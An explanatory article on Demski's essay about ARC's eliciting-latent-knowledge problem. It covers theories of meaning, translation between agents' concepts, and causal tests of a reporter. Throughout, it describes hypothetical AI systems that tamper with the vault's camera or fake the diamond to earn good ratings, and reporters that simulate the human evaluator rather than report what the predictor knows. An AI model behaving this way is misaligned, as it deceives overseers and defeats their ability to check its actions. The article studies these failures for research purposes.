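# Abram Demski's "ELK Thought Dump" on eliciting latent knowledge

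## The problem ARC posed and how the post came about

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI safety. A model that learns to predict the future may carry information in its internal calculations that its human overseers cannot observe, and the problem is how to train it to report that information honestly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, posed the problem in December 2021 and then ran a prize contest for ideas about how to solve it. Abram Demski, a researcher who works on the theory of agents, was one of the winners. On 28 February 2022 he published "ELK Thought Dump", an essay that treats ELK as a problem about meaning, since training a model to translate its beliefs into human terms first requires saying what would make a translation correct.

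### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem with a toy case. The SmartVault is a building that guards a diamond. An AI operates its vast array of sensors and actuators, because the combinations that would stop a sophisticated thief are too complicated for a person to work out. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next if the system took those actions. People rate some of these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate the ratings, and a planner searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video would score well.

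The weakness is that people rate only the predicted video. A thief could put a screen showing the undisturbed room in front of the camera and take the diamond. The predicted video would look perfect, so a plan that allowed this would be rated as highly as one that stopped the thief. The planner could also earn the same rating by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because sufficiently complicated plans might get around any set of sensors. They also think it is dangerous for people to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

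If the predictor forecasts a steady image of a diamond *because* a screen will go up, then its calculation must include the screen somewhere. In that sense the predictor "knows" that the picture is false. (ARC gives no formal definition of knowledge, and Demski's post later tries to supply one.) If people could get this information by asking a question, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

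### Two reporters with the same score

ARC's first idea is to attach a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Nobody can reliably answer the questions in hard cases, so the trainers use easy ones. They put the vault under the control of a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are obvious to anyone watching, and they label only what they are confident about. They hope that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

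To test that hope, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, which is a diagram of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which, with probabilities for each dependence. One variable might stand for the voltage on a wire, another for whether a robber is in the room. The predictor fixes the variables for the actions and the first part of the video, computes probabilities for all the others, and uses these to predict the second part of the video. The human overseer reasons with a different Bayes net.

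Two different reporters fit the training data. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the human's. Suppose the predictor has a variable recording what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond among the points and sets the human's variable to match. The *human simulator* computes what a person who saw the actions and the predicted video would conclude, and it uses almost none of the predictor's variables.

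| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft behind a fake picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data, since people would mislabel the third. The reporters give the same answers on those two rows, so they get the same loss, the error score that training tries to reduce, and we can't tell which of them training will produce. If anything, training is more likely to produce the wrong one, the human simulator. When a person does mislabel an example, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and gets a lower loss than the direct translator, which answers correctly.

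### Builder and breaker

That exchange was one round of the game ARC uses to do its research. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a conceivable world in which the strategy produces a dishonest reporter. The builder can then argue that this world makes no sense, or abandon the strategy and propose another. The breaker does not have to show that the world is likely, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that keeps working however capable models become. They worry that a method that only works on today's models could fail with little warning. But the failure must be flagrant rather than borderline, meaning that the model understands the question and has the information to answer it better, yet gives a plainly wrong answer.

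Several rounds of the report are about better data. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only a few others will miss it, and so will a reporter that imitates that observer. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred will pass the test and still fail on an attack that no human could conceive of.

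The builder next proposes having AI assistants expand what people understand. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model to reduce its errors, may build facts about the world into a model using far less computation than anything resembling science. In that case, the predictor would still contain information its overseers lack, even if they had comparable computing resources. So the builder suggests that people adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best. But the best net may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people who reason with it could predict the video very well and still be unable to label anything else.

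Other rounds penalise the human simulator for how it works. It has to contain an entire model of a human, so a complexity penalty should count against it. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The model of the human stays the same size while the translation grows, with no obvious limit, until imitating a person is simpler. The breaker has a similar reply to a penalty on computing time, but Christiano and colleagues find that reply less conclusive, because a clever choice of questions might still make imitation require a lot of computation.

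The remaining problem is *ontology identification*. An ontology is the set of concepts in which someone describes the world, and the term covers the special case where the predictor does ordinary inference in a probabilistic model and the only difficulty is working out how its concepts correspond to ours. In the textbook example, an AI models the world as atoms while its overseers think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues expect something messier, closer to the inside of a large language model, where much of the computation resembles no human abstraction. They credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with taking an interest in the problem long before they did, and they were unsure whether it made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty of ELK. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report* (2021), expressed less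 uncertainty and described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

A philosophical essay is relevant here because ARC got stuck on a translation for which nobody had a general standard of correctness. Theories of meaning would have been little help with a detail of training.

### An impossibility proof

ARC argued from examples, using informal counterexamples. In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues put part of the argument into mathematics in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the utility that training rewards. They define an agent as a rule that supplies a policy for every possible shift in the environment, and call it *robustly capable* if that policy is always the best one available.

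They then separate two properties that are easy to run together. An answer is *truthful* if the variable in question really has the value stated. It is *honest* if the stated value is the one the agent considers most probable. In symbols, when the agent observes o, the answer y to a question about variable Y is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every alternative y′,

where Pr_A is the probability in the agent's own model of the world. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the gap with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. On the rare occasion when they are wrong, the referee who repeats their call is honest and not truthful. The definition asks for a best guess, so confidence is not required: an agent that gives "rain" a 40 percent chance and two other kinds of weather 30 percent each is honest if it answers "rain".

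In suitable environments the two properties coincide, provided the agent is capable enough and its observations settle the answer. That makes it tempting to reward true answers and expect honesty to follow. Two theorems show what can go wrong:

- If the evaluator who marks the answers makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent ends up dishonest. It gives the answer the evaluator would give.
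- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents *may* still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

The proof of the second theorem compares two possible goals, one that rewards stating the most probable value and one that rewards agreeing with the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is never wrong, the same policies are optimal for both, so an agent that pursues agreement everywhere looks fully capable in training. If the agent then faces a situation where the evaluator is wrong, the two goals require different answers, and the agent gives the evaluator's. Because the strategy is indifferent, it does not rule this agent out.

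The words "indifferent" and "may" limit the theorem's claim. It shows that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty. It does not establish how often training would go wrong in practice, and it does not cover a strategy that favours some models over others because of how they work inside. Four years earlier, in its contest rules, *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already warned entrants that better data would probably not be enough and that the training objective would need a term that depends on the model's structure.

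The proof also leaves out ontology mismatch, the part of ELK that concerns Demski, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. So honesty is hard to guarantee even for an agent that already thinks in human concepts. For an agent that does not, they doubt whether the problem is well defined, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

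### The contest and the post

ARC opened its contest on 3 January 2022, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 and a deadline of 15 February. An entry had to survive every counterexample ARC had already described, so that the breaker would need to come up with a new one, but it did not have to solve ELK. Even this was hard, because ARC listed nine features of a hostile world that a proposal had to cope with at the same time. In such a world, the translation can be arbitrarily complex, a model can work out what a person will wrongly believe before it works out the truth, and successful tampering may be impossible to reveal afterward.

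The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) followed on 9 March. ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but nobody got the $50,000. ARC grouped the winners by idea. The largest group, with sixteen entries, proposed training a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI. Demski was the only winner under "use reporter to define causal interventions", which roughly means changing the predictor's state and checking whether the reporter's other answers change in a sensible way. Along with the awards, ARC published counterexamples to the winning ideas, including Demski's, and admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls". A prize therefore meant that an idea had got past the known objections, not that it worked.

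Demski came to the problem from agent foundations, the study of what agents are and how they reason. According to his profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, he is best known for *Embedded Agency*, written with Scott Garrabrant, and tries to clarify concepts including trust, meaning and interpretability.

LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an index page on the forum where much of this discussion took place, dates Demski's post to 28 February, thirteen days after the contest closed and nine days before the results. The post came out of a couple of weeks' work on ELK. Demski calls it somewhat disorganised and says that he found its theme, the connection between ELK and familiar ideas in philosophy, only afterwards. He doesn't summarise ARC's report, because he is writing for people who have read it. He offers everything in the post as threads for further research,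 many of which could have become long posts of their own.

Demski numbers only the sections that contain a "semi-concrete" proposal for ELK, so the section numbered 2 is not the second section. The long discussions of truth and meaning that lead up to the proposals have no numbers.

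## What it means to translate one agent's beliefs into another's

ARC lacked a standard of correctness, and Demski looks for one in semantics, the study of what gives words and beliefs their meaning. He starts with the account of meaning that most of his readers already accept.

### Truth as correspondence

According to the *correspondence theory of truth*, a belief is true when it matches reality. Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) introduces the theory through an image popular on LessWrong, in which beliefs are a map and the world is the territory. A paper map has a scale and a key, which define how its marks relate to hills and roads. The theory is incomplete until somebody specifies something similar for beliefs.

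People sometimes answer with a schema from the logician Alfred Tarski: "P" is true if and only if P. So "the moon is made of blue cheese" is true if and only if the moon is made of blue cheese. Demski does not dispute this, but someone who wants to know how those words relate to the moon learns only that the relation is called truth. The schema is even less help with ELK, because the left-hand side would be a pattern of numbers inside the predictor, and anyone who could write the right-hand side would already have translated it. Logicians have built elaborate theories on the schema, mainly to avoid paradoxes like "this sentence is false". These theories keep talk of truth consistent and clarify truth in logic and mathematics, but they are little help in determining whether there is a diamond in a vault.

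Demski is interested in truth as a way to understand meaning. His hypothesis, which he calls truth-functional semantics, is that the meaning of an assertion is fully captured by the conditions under which it is true, false or something else, such as nonsensical. If that is right, a human sentence correctly translates a state of the predictor when the two are true in exactly the same situations. Someone applying this standard has to judge what is true in each situation, and the result depends on how much they know.

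### An interpreter who knows everything

Philosophers imagine a *radical interpreter*, who has all the information needed to work out what a language means but does not yet understand it. Donald Davidson and David Lewis each published a paper called "Radical Interpretation" in the 1970s, but gave the interpreter different evidence. Davidson's interpreter observes which sentences people hold true in which circumstances, and assumes that these people are mostly right. Lewis's interpreter starts from all the physical facts about a person and must work out that person's beliefs, desires and language.

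Demski argues that, on the correspondence theory, to look for a match the interpreter would need to know every physical fact the language could refer to. In the SmartVault, such an interpreter would know whether the diamond was still behind the screen, which ARC's trainers cannot find out.

Demski finds the thought experiment useful but thinks it assumes too much. Its interpreter sees reality directly, without describing it in any language, which is hard to imagine. Any formal version has to represent reality as some data type, such as a list of particles and their positions or the history of a computation. The account of meaning then depends on that choice, and if the world turns out to have some other form, we can no longer use it to explain what anything meant.

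Demski calls this a variant of the *realizability assumption*, which he and Scott Garrabrant discuss in *Embedded Agency*. A learner that spreads its probability over a set of hypotheses and updates on evidence meets this assumption if the true world is one of those hypotheses and starts with a probability above zero. Many guarantees that such a learner will eventually predict well depend on the assumption. But an agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world and cannot hold a complete description of it, so the assumption generally fails for real agents.

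For example, suppose the learner considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 60 percent of the time or that it lands heads 40 percent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds drift up and down and never settle. Given enough flips, the learner becomes almost certain of one false hypothesis, then of the other, over and over.

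So Demski replaces the all-knowing interpreter with an ordinary one. Alice, who has limited knowledge and computing power, looks inside Bob's head and tries to judge which of his beliefs are true. She can only compare them with her own, so when she decides that Bob is right, she is agreeing with him. If she is wrong about something, she will also misjudge Bob's belief about it. She doesn't need a format for reality, because she is comparing beliefs with other beliefs.

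### First-person and third-person perspectives

Alice still has to get Bob's beliefs into a form she can compare with hers. Two idealised theories of reasoning show why this is hard. *Solomonoff induction* predicts a stream of observations by weighing all the computer programs that could have produced it, giving more weight to shorter programs. *AIXI* is an agent that uses such predictions to choose its actions. Both theories treat knowledge as the ability to predict observations, and the programs that make the predictions are black boxes. The predictor in ELK is also a black box, since all we know about it is that it predicts well.

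Demski uses the term *first-person perspective* for beliefs stated only in terms of one agent's own observations. He has no objection to judging hypotheses by their predictions while an agent is learning, but he finds the first-person perspective solipsistic as a theory of truth because it leaves no room for truths about other people or external objects. It also leaves unclear what it would mean to translate Bob's beliefs into Alice's. Their sensors may differ, and even if they were identical, nobody would want to copy Bob's predictions into Alice's head, since they are looking at different things.

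People communicate using what Demski calls a *third-person perspective*, a language for beliefs that transfers easily from one agent to another. For example, "left" is a first-person word. Demski was facing north as he wrote, so the third-person word for his left was "west", which Alice can use whichever way she is facing. Demski considers a language more objective the more perspectives it translates into easily. Once Alice and Bob have both translated their beliefs into the shared language, their beliefs correspond if they are equal.

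In Demski's framing, the reporter's job is to translate the predictor's first-person perspective into the human third-person perspective. He admits that he has not yet explained what makes a translation good or bad, and he doesn't attempt a mathematical theory of perspectives.

Rubi Hudson, who wrote a distillation of the post in July 2022, worked through a small example. There are three events, A, B and C, and eight possible worlds, one for each combination. The worlds are numbered 0 to 7 in binary, where the rightmost digit shows whether A happens, the middle digit whether B happens and the leftmost digit whether C happens. All eight start out equally likely. The actual world is 5, or 101, where A and C happen and B doesn't. Agent 1 can observe only A and B, and Agent 2 can observe only B and C.

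| World | Binary | What happens | Agent 1's belief in the shared language | The same belief after a round trip through Agent 2's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | Nothing | 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 001 | A | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 010 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 011 | A and B | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | C | 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 101 | A and C | 50% | 25% |
| 6 | 110 | B and C | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 111 | A, B and C | 0 | 0 |

Agent 1 observes that A happened and B did not. Only worlds 1 and 5 fit, so each gets 50 percent in the shared language. To put this into Agent 2's terms, we add up the probabilities of the worlds in which each event happens, which gives 0 for B and 50 percent for C. Agent 2 has seen that C happened and B didn't, so it concludes that Agent 1 is right about B and doesn't know whether C happened.

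The translation loses information because Agent 2 has no term for A. If we translate the result back, the half of the probability without C spreads evenly over worlds 0 and 1, and the half with C spreads evenly over worlds 4 and 5. Agent 1 was certain that A had happened, but the beliefs it gets back give A only a 50 percent chance.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If world 5 had been three times as likely as world 1, the same observation by Agent 1 would have translated into a 75 percent chance of C. Hudson notes that it is unclear how to choose these probabilities for an outside perspective. A more serious problem for ELK is that both agents' beliefs come already sorted into A, B and C, while the predictor's internal state has no such labels. The example shows how to translate beliefs once somebody has matched the ontologies, but ARC was stuck on matching them.

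### Agreement, truth and interpretation

A commenter on Demski's post objected that this procedure tests only whether Alice and Bob agree, not whether Bob's beliefs correspond to reality. That is correct, and Demski had already said that objective truth, independent of any agent, was what remained to be explained. The objection is weaker against the account of translation. Suppose Alice believes the diamond is on its pedestal, and Bob's belief translates as "the diamond is gone". Alice may wrongly conclude that Bob is mistaken, but she now knows what he thinks and can look into it. A reporter that revealed disagreements like this would be doing what ARC wants.

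In *For ELK truth is mostly a distraction*, the forum user c.trout thinks that truth is the wrong thing to aim at, and describes the reporter as a logician might. The trainers' answers are a set of sentences, and the reporter contains a dictionary that links each word to something in the predictor. Training searches for a dictionary that makes the sentences true. The intended dictionary links "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds, but a scrambled one might link it to the representation of eggs and still make the answers true. Because trainers make mistakes, a scrambled dictionary could make more of their answers true than the intended one does, and training would then select it.

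More data and a penalty on complexity would rule out many scrambled dictionaries. They might not rule out what c.trout calls a Gödelizer, a reporter that works out what the trainers would say and then constructs a dictionary that makes it true. The idea comes from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. The analogy is loose, since a logician using the theorem can choose what the sentences are about, while a reporter can only use what is in the predictor. Still, a large predictor contains a lot that a reporter could use. Everything a Gödelizer said would be true by its own dictionary, but it would be no more useful than a human simulator.

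At the other extreme, a reporter could aim at the truth about the vault. It would then have to check the predictor's beliefs against the world, which c.trout regards as a project to automate science. Whenever the predictor was wrong, this reporter would also not reveal what the predictor thought. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, c.trout wants answers that are honest rather than truthful. The problem is then to find the intended meaning of the predictor's terms, as scholars had to do with hieroglyphs before the Rosetta Stone was discovered.

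To do this, c.trout would train the reporter to imitate experts who interpret the insides of neural networks, and have it trace how each of the predictor's terms developed during training. This history matters because structure alone may not determine what a term refers to. Without its labels, a model of the solar system could pass for a model of an atom. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because people gave the planet that name in 1846.

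This is closer to Demski's position than the title suggests, because he too cares about truth only as a way to get at meaning. He and c.trout differ on how much truth can help. c.trout points out that philosophers who study truth-conditions mostly assume we know what the words mean, and in ELK we don't.

Even a correct interpretation can leave out what people care about. In another of c.trout's examples, the vault holds a lump of jade in 1763. A century later, people discovered that "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose the plan would turn one into the other. If the owners ask whether the jade is still in the vault, the right answer is yes, even if they would have wanted to keep jadeite. c.trout suggests that the reporter could check whether each answer depends on how people might later refine their concepts, and warn them if it does. But a very capable predictor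 might trigger this warning all the time, and the owners would not know what to do about it.

### Meaning as use, and Gödel's theorem

Demski wants a reporter that can pass on everything people might want to know from the predictor, including mathematics. He notes that John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, would settle for detecting a screen in front of the camera. Mathematics is awkward for the correspondence theory because it isn't obvious what a theorem corresponds to. Someone who believes that theorems are meaningful, that their meaning lies in their truth-conditions, and that truth is correspondence has to accept *platonism*, the view that the territory contains mathematical facts. Platonism is hard to reconcile with the belief that only physical things exist. It fits a little better with the idea that reality consists of computations, although strict believers in that idea would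 probably count only some of mathematics as meaningful, such as statements about finite things.

An alternative, *inferentialism*, holds that the meaning of a term depends only on its use. If one mathematician writes "@" wherever another writes "2", and follows all the same rules, then "@" means 2. This suggests that a translation should match terms that play the same role. That standard has some appeal for ELK because the overseers have the predictor's full calculation and could in principle trace how it uses each internal quantity. But it only makes sense for third-person language, because two people can use "left" and "me" by identical rules and mean different things.

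Inferentialists usually apply their account of meaning only to logical terms. Demski extends it to conclusions drawn from observation and to decisions about how to act. If Bob concludes "I see a fish" whenever he sees scales and fins, that inference is part of how he uses the word "fish". The word's use might then determine its truth-conditions, which would connect it to the world, so an inferentialist could still distinguish the map from the territory.

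Gödel's first incompleteness theorem makes this combination difficult. It applies to any formal system that is consistent, has axioms a computer could list, and can prove a modest amount of arithmetic. Every such system has a sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. (Gödel's own proof needed a condition slightly stronger than consistency, which J. Barkley Rosser later removed by changing the sentence.) Gödel's sentence, G, amounts to "I am not provable in this system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore does not prove G. This is what G asserts, so G appears to be true.

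Suppose the use of arithmetical terms consists only of the axioms and rules of inference. These neither prove nor disprove G, so if G is true, something besides use makes it true. Demski concludes that inferentialists apparently have to give up truth-conditions, deny that G is true, or do both.

An inferentialist could reply that mathematicians' use of their terms goes beyond any one set of axioms. People accept G because of an argument, and making that argument is a use of mathematical language. The argument assumes that the system is consistent. The system cannot prove this, but mathematicians accept it in practice. If that acceptance counts as use, then use settles G. However, adding consistency as an axiom produces a stronger system with a Gödel sentence of its own. The inferentialist would then have to say that no fixed list of rules ever captures mathematical use. That might be true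 of people, but it is harder to believe of a trained predictor, which is a fixed program. For the vault, the problem may not matter much, since the location of a diamond does not depend on an undecidable sentence.

### Later work on when concepts match

In 2022 Demski had no mathematical account of when one agent's concepts translate into another's. The partial accounts that have appeared since concern *latent variables*, quantities such as the bias of a coin that an agent posits to explain what it observes. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee a translation between agents who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables.

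The two conditions are that the observations are independent of each other once we know the latent variable, and that we can recover the latent variable from any one of them. For example, suppose we flip the same coin in several batches of many thousands of flips each. Once we know the coin's bias, seeing one batch doesn't help us predict another, and we can estimate the bias almost exactly from any single batch.

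Suppose Alice and Bob each have a variable that meets both conditions exactly. Alice's variable can be worked out from either batch alone. Given Bob's variable, the two batches are independent, and two independent quantities cannot both determine the same answer unless that answer is already fixed. So Bob's variable fixes Alice's, and by the same argument hers fixes his, which guarantees a translation between them. The theorems in *Natural Latents* also allow for small violations of the conditions.

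Demski's *Condensation* (2025) presents a related theory by Sam Eisenstat, which deals with whole systems of concepts. Demski compares it to running an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk fetches. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, putting the equations in a separate notebook tagged with both subjects means the clerk doesn't fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both.

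In an example from Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026), a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Storing each word separately takes 2 bits per word. Answering a question about the first two words then requires 4 bits, because both entries include the topic, although the words contain only 3 bits of information. If the topic has its own entry, answering the same question requires 3 bits, one for the topic and one for each word.

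Eisenstat proved that any two systems that come close enough to the minimum cost must have approximately matching latent variables. As Demski puts it, people who condense the same data well will be able to translate between their conceptual schemes. This partly answers his puzzle from 2022 without requiring an interpreter who knows everything.

In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski explains that translation requires the agents to share a few "given" variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. They need to agree that these quantities exist, but not on every question about them. In ELK, the predicted video might serve as a given variable, since both the predictor and the humans can refer to it. But nothing in ARC's training setup ensures that the predictor organises its information efficiently in Eisenstat's sense. Demski also notes that good condensation isn't always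 possible and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. The theory also assumes that questions arrive several at a time, which he finds hard to justify except by the results it gives.

The match between two agents' latent variables need not be one to one. In *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026), a one-to-one match requires that both systems be almost perfect and that the variables within each be clearly separated in what they affect. Without that separation, a small set of Bob's variables determines each of Alice's, and vice versa. Eisenstat's example is a random walk, a path that goes up or down at random at each step. Two agents can summarise the walk by cutting it into intervals at different places. Their variables won't line up exactly, but a few of one agent's will determine one of the other's fairly well. Translating between them would be like rendering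 a word with a phrase. Eisenstat would like less artificial examples and is still looking for weaker conditions that cover more of the interesting cases.

These results also bear on objective truth, though it's not clear how far. According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory of natural latents is too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent things. Eisenstat prefers an intersubjective view, in which agents can share concepts even if no representation is right for everyone. But Demski observes that the mathematics so far does not reflect this preference, since it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latent variables.

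There is little evidence yet about whether real models meet the conditions. Kirchner computed Eisenstat's cost for features extracted from small language models, including GPT-2 small, and found that it gave a sensible ranking of extraction methods. Kirchner did not test whether two low-cost representations agree on their concepts, but suggests training two feature extractors from different random starting points and comparing the resulting features.

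## Testing a reporter by changing the predictor's beliefs

A good translation should preserve both what an agent thinks is happening and what the agent thinks would happen if something were different. Demski long believed that this was the key to the correspondence theory of truth, and he based his first proposals for ELK on it.

Demski reaches the idea through *computationalism*, the view that what is real is what is computed. A computationalist thinks that a detailed simulation of a brain would be as conscious as a biological brain, since it would have no way to tell that it wasn't biological. If we discovered that we live in a simulation, a physicalist would have to revise their view of what the world is made of, while a computationalist would mainly want to know whether we could get out or influence anything outside.

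This view needs a rule for deciding which computations a physical thing carries out. Demski uses *counterfactual correspondence*, under which a model matches a thing if every intervention on one has the matching consequences in the other. For example, a wiring diagram matches a house if flipping any switch has the same effect on the lamps in the diagram as in the house. Showing correctly which lamps are on now isn't enough. Demski also wants an approximate version, because people can be partly wrong about causes and still be talking about something.

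### The objection that everything computes everything

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the argument. A rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so between 12:00 and 12:07 it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Let s1 be the states it passes through in the first minute, s2 those in the second, and so on up to s7. If A means "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B means "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just like a machine that alternates between A and B. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, so if running the right computation is enough to have a mind, the rock has one.

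Demski thinks that such arguments fail if we define computation carefully, but he doesn't defend this in the post. When a reader asked for a definition, another reader linked a defence by David Chalmers. A third reader had written an undergraduate thesis on the problem and tentatively concluded that it had no solution.

Chalmers replies that the rock matches only one run of the machine. A real implementation must also make the right transitions in circumstances that never arose. If it were in state A, however it got there, it would have to move to B. Putnam's rock fails this test because a slightly different environment at 12:03 could have sent it into another state.

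But Chalmers also shows that counterfactuals alone rule out less than we might expect. An object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it implements every automaton without inputs. If the object also keeps a record of its inputs, it implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. For example, a device that always outputs zero would, with a dial and such a record, implement a program that runs a long test of whether a number is prime and then outputs zero either way.

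Chalmers therefore adds a requirement about internal structure. In a *combinatorial state automaton*, the state is a list of components, and the next value of each can depend on the current values of all the others. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and every combination of values leads to the right next state. A system could fake this only if each region recorded the contents of all the regions at every step. With three components, such a system would grow to about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps.

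Chalmers concedes that his definition still lets in these impossibly large fakes. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, but he can't simply drop the requirement. If an arbitrary mapping from the whole system could fix the value of each component, the extra structure would be lost.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, falls back on a weaker claim, that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given run. This may be a problem for a theory of consciousness, but it does not undermine Demski's use of the idea, because the trainers could learn nothing from a match with a single run about cases that did not occur.

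### Matching any network to any algorithm

The problem of arbitrary mappings has returned in research on neural networks, where researchers can intervene on any part of the system. Individual neurons rarely correspond to concepts, so researchers first apply an *alignment map*, an invertible function that converts a layer's activity into a new set of variables. They then match some of these to variables in an algorithm they think the network may be using. To test the match, they run the network on one input, replace one of the matched variables with its value on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

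Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild conditions any network that performs a task passes this test for any algorithm that performs the same task. Passing therefore doesn't show which of those algorithms the network uses. The conditions are that there are countably many possible inputs, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has some state that would produce each output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

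Their experiments also cover networks that cannot do the task. In one experiment, a sentence introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and stops right before naming the person Kristi gives something to. The language model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm finds which of the two names is repeated and outputs the other. With a flexible non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm almost perfectly to models with random weights. With linear maps, which are much more restricted, they came close to a perfect match only after the model was fully trained.

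A random network has not learned to track who gives what to whom, so much of the perfect match must come from the map. However, the map failed when the test sentences used names missing from the map's training data, and Sutter and colleagues compare the construction in their proof to extreme overfitting. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. They accept that such a map shows how to control the network and are willing to call this "implementation", but they think it explains little unless it also helps predict what the network will do on new inputs.

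A reporter in ELK is also a kind of map. If training accepts any translation that passes causal tests, it could select one that constructs a plausible human story from the predictor's raw information without revealing what the predictor worked out. Such a translation would resemble the scrambled dictionaries in *For ELK truth is mostly a distraction*. Allowing only linear reporters would exclude many of these translations, but it would also exclude the honest one if the predictor stored what people wanted to know in a non-linear form. Tests on new inputs would help, but the most important inputs in ELK are those where people can't check the answers.

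A commenter on Demski's post suggested infra-Bayesian physicalism as a different way to decide which computations are running. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes agents whose hypotheses cover both computations and physical states. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe executes. The transform requires a kind of uncertainty that no single probability can express. With ordinary probabilities, it would imply that more or less every program is always running, which is close to Putnam's conclusion.

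In the same thread, somebody asked whether identifying the running computations could replace direct translation. The commenter answered that the results would be in a formal language, so another system would still have to translate them into something people understand, probably ordinary language. A method that could do this reliably might be good enough to use directly on whatever people wanted the AI to do, making the theory unnecessary. The commenter did not know whether any available method was good enough for either purpose.

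### Penalising causal mismatch

Demski's proposal 1 uses counterfactual correspondence as a training penalty. Each reporter in effect translates certain features of the predictor into human concepts. The trainers penalise the reporter whenever they find an intervention whose consequences should match under this translation but don't.

This would go wrong if the predictor understood causes better than people do, because the trainers would then penalise a correct translation. To reduce the problem, Demski suggests that people assign probabilities to different causal models and average the penalty over them. In symbols, the penalty for a reporter R is

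Σ P(m) × mismatch(R, m), summed over the causal models m,

where P(m) is the probability people give to model m and mismatch(R, m) measures how badly the reporter's story fits it.

Suppose people are 90 percent sure that cutting the vault's power would turn off the camera, and think there is a 10 percent chance that a hidden battery would keep it running. If a story is penalized one point under each model it doesn't fit, a reporter whose story fits only the first model gets an average penalty of 0.1, and one whose story fits only the battery model gets 0.9. This usually makes sense, because a story that fits only improbable models is probably wrong. But if there is a battery and the predictor has discovered it, the honest reporter gets the larger penalty. Demski claims only that the penalty would provide a lot of information about which reporters are better.

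The result also depends on what the trainers intervene on. In proposal 1.1, they intervene on the predictor's physical calculation. The idea is that a mental model works like a scale model. In a computer simulation of a hurricane, changing the air pressure at one point sets off much the same chain of effects as it would in the real storm. If all models worked like this, people could find where the predictor was thinking about a hurricane by looking for a calculation with the same pattern of causes and effects.

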